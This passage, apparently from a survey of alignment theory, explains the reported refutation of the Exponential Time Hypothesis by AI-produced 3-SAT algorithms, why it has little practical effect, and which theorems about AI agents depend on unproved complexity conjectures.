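Many lower bounds in computer science are conditional on an unproved conjecture. In October 2026, one of the most widely used of these conjectures turned out to be false.

It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three holds". Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time is roughly

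$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, so ETH is false. Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards.

A theorem of the form "if ETH is true, this problem is hard" is still correct, but it no longer gives any reason to think the problem is hard. In at least one case, the conclusion was false too. Cluster Editing asks whether adding or removing at most *k* links can turn a network into separate groups, with all possible links within each group and none between groups. Researchers had used ETH to refute a conjecture that the problem can be solved in time subexponential in *k*, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) proves that it can.

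*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several other problems for which the new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't seem to help, though nobody knows for certain. Most require a solution whose parts are all connected, and the natural way to express this in 3-SAT adds so many variables that the speed-up disappears.

Many of the old bounds need only a small change. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out exponents such as *n*^0.99 but allows the new algorithm. For the problem of finding a round trip that visits every junction of a flat road map once, ETH implied that the exponent had to grow at least as fast as *n*^0.5, and the older hypothesis still rules out an exponent as low as *n*^0.49. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) bases its bounds on a different conjecture.

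A conjecture can also become a theorem. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow defended the use of strong assumptions, including a stronger version of ETH and the unique games conjecture. He admitted that nobody could be completely confident in them, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Ten years later, AI refuted the stronger version of ETH and proved the unique games conjecture within a month. The proof, reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), strengthens the results that had relied on the conjecture.

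Part of the evidence for such conjectures was that many capable people had failed to find a faster algorithm. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a note from about two years earlier that gives this reason for several similar beliefs and adds that it isn't mathematical evidence.

### A refutation with no practical effect

The refutation of ETH hardly matters to anyone who needs to solve a 3-SAT problem. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has fewer than 2³⁰⁰ atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that methods like Anthropic's can't gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

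Practical programs for this problem use a different method, which learns a new condition from each dead end. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method. These programs were solving industrial problems with many thousands of variables while most researchers believed ETH. The hypothesis was about the hardest formulas as *n* grows without limit, so it was a poor guide to the difficulty of ordinary formulas before and after its refutation.

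The same caution applies to bounds on the resources alignment requires. Before acting on one, a designer needs to know how large its constants are and whether real objectives resemble the difficult ones in the proof. Nayebi's paper doesn't establish either.

### Which theorems about agents are conditional

None of the main theorems about agents depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The proofs about AIXI, shutdown, arbitrary programs and trust in a successor don't use conjectures about running time. Nayebi's communication bounds don't either, since they count messages and allow the agents unlimited computation.

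The theorem on the tradeoff for public advice is unconditional, but it is interesting only if the attacker couldn't have found the best strategy alone. For the main version, this requires that some problems solvable in polynomial time are harder than linear equations in a precise sense, which nobody has proved. For the version with divided resources, it requires that P ≠ NP. The new 3-SAT algorithm refutes neither conjecture, because it is still far slower than polynomial time.

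Two other negative arguments do rest directly on unproved conjectures: ARC's case against studying only a network's finished weights, and Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that a preference for simplicity won't reveal a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove, without relying on a conjecture, that behaviour fits every reward function.
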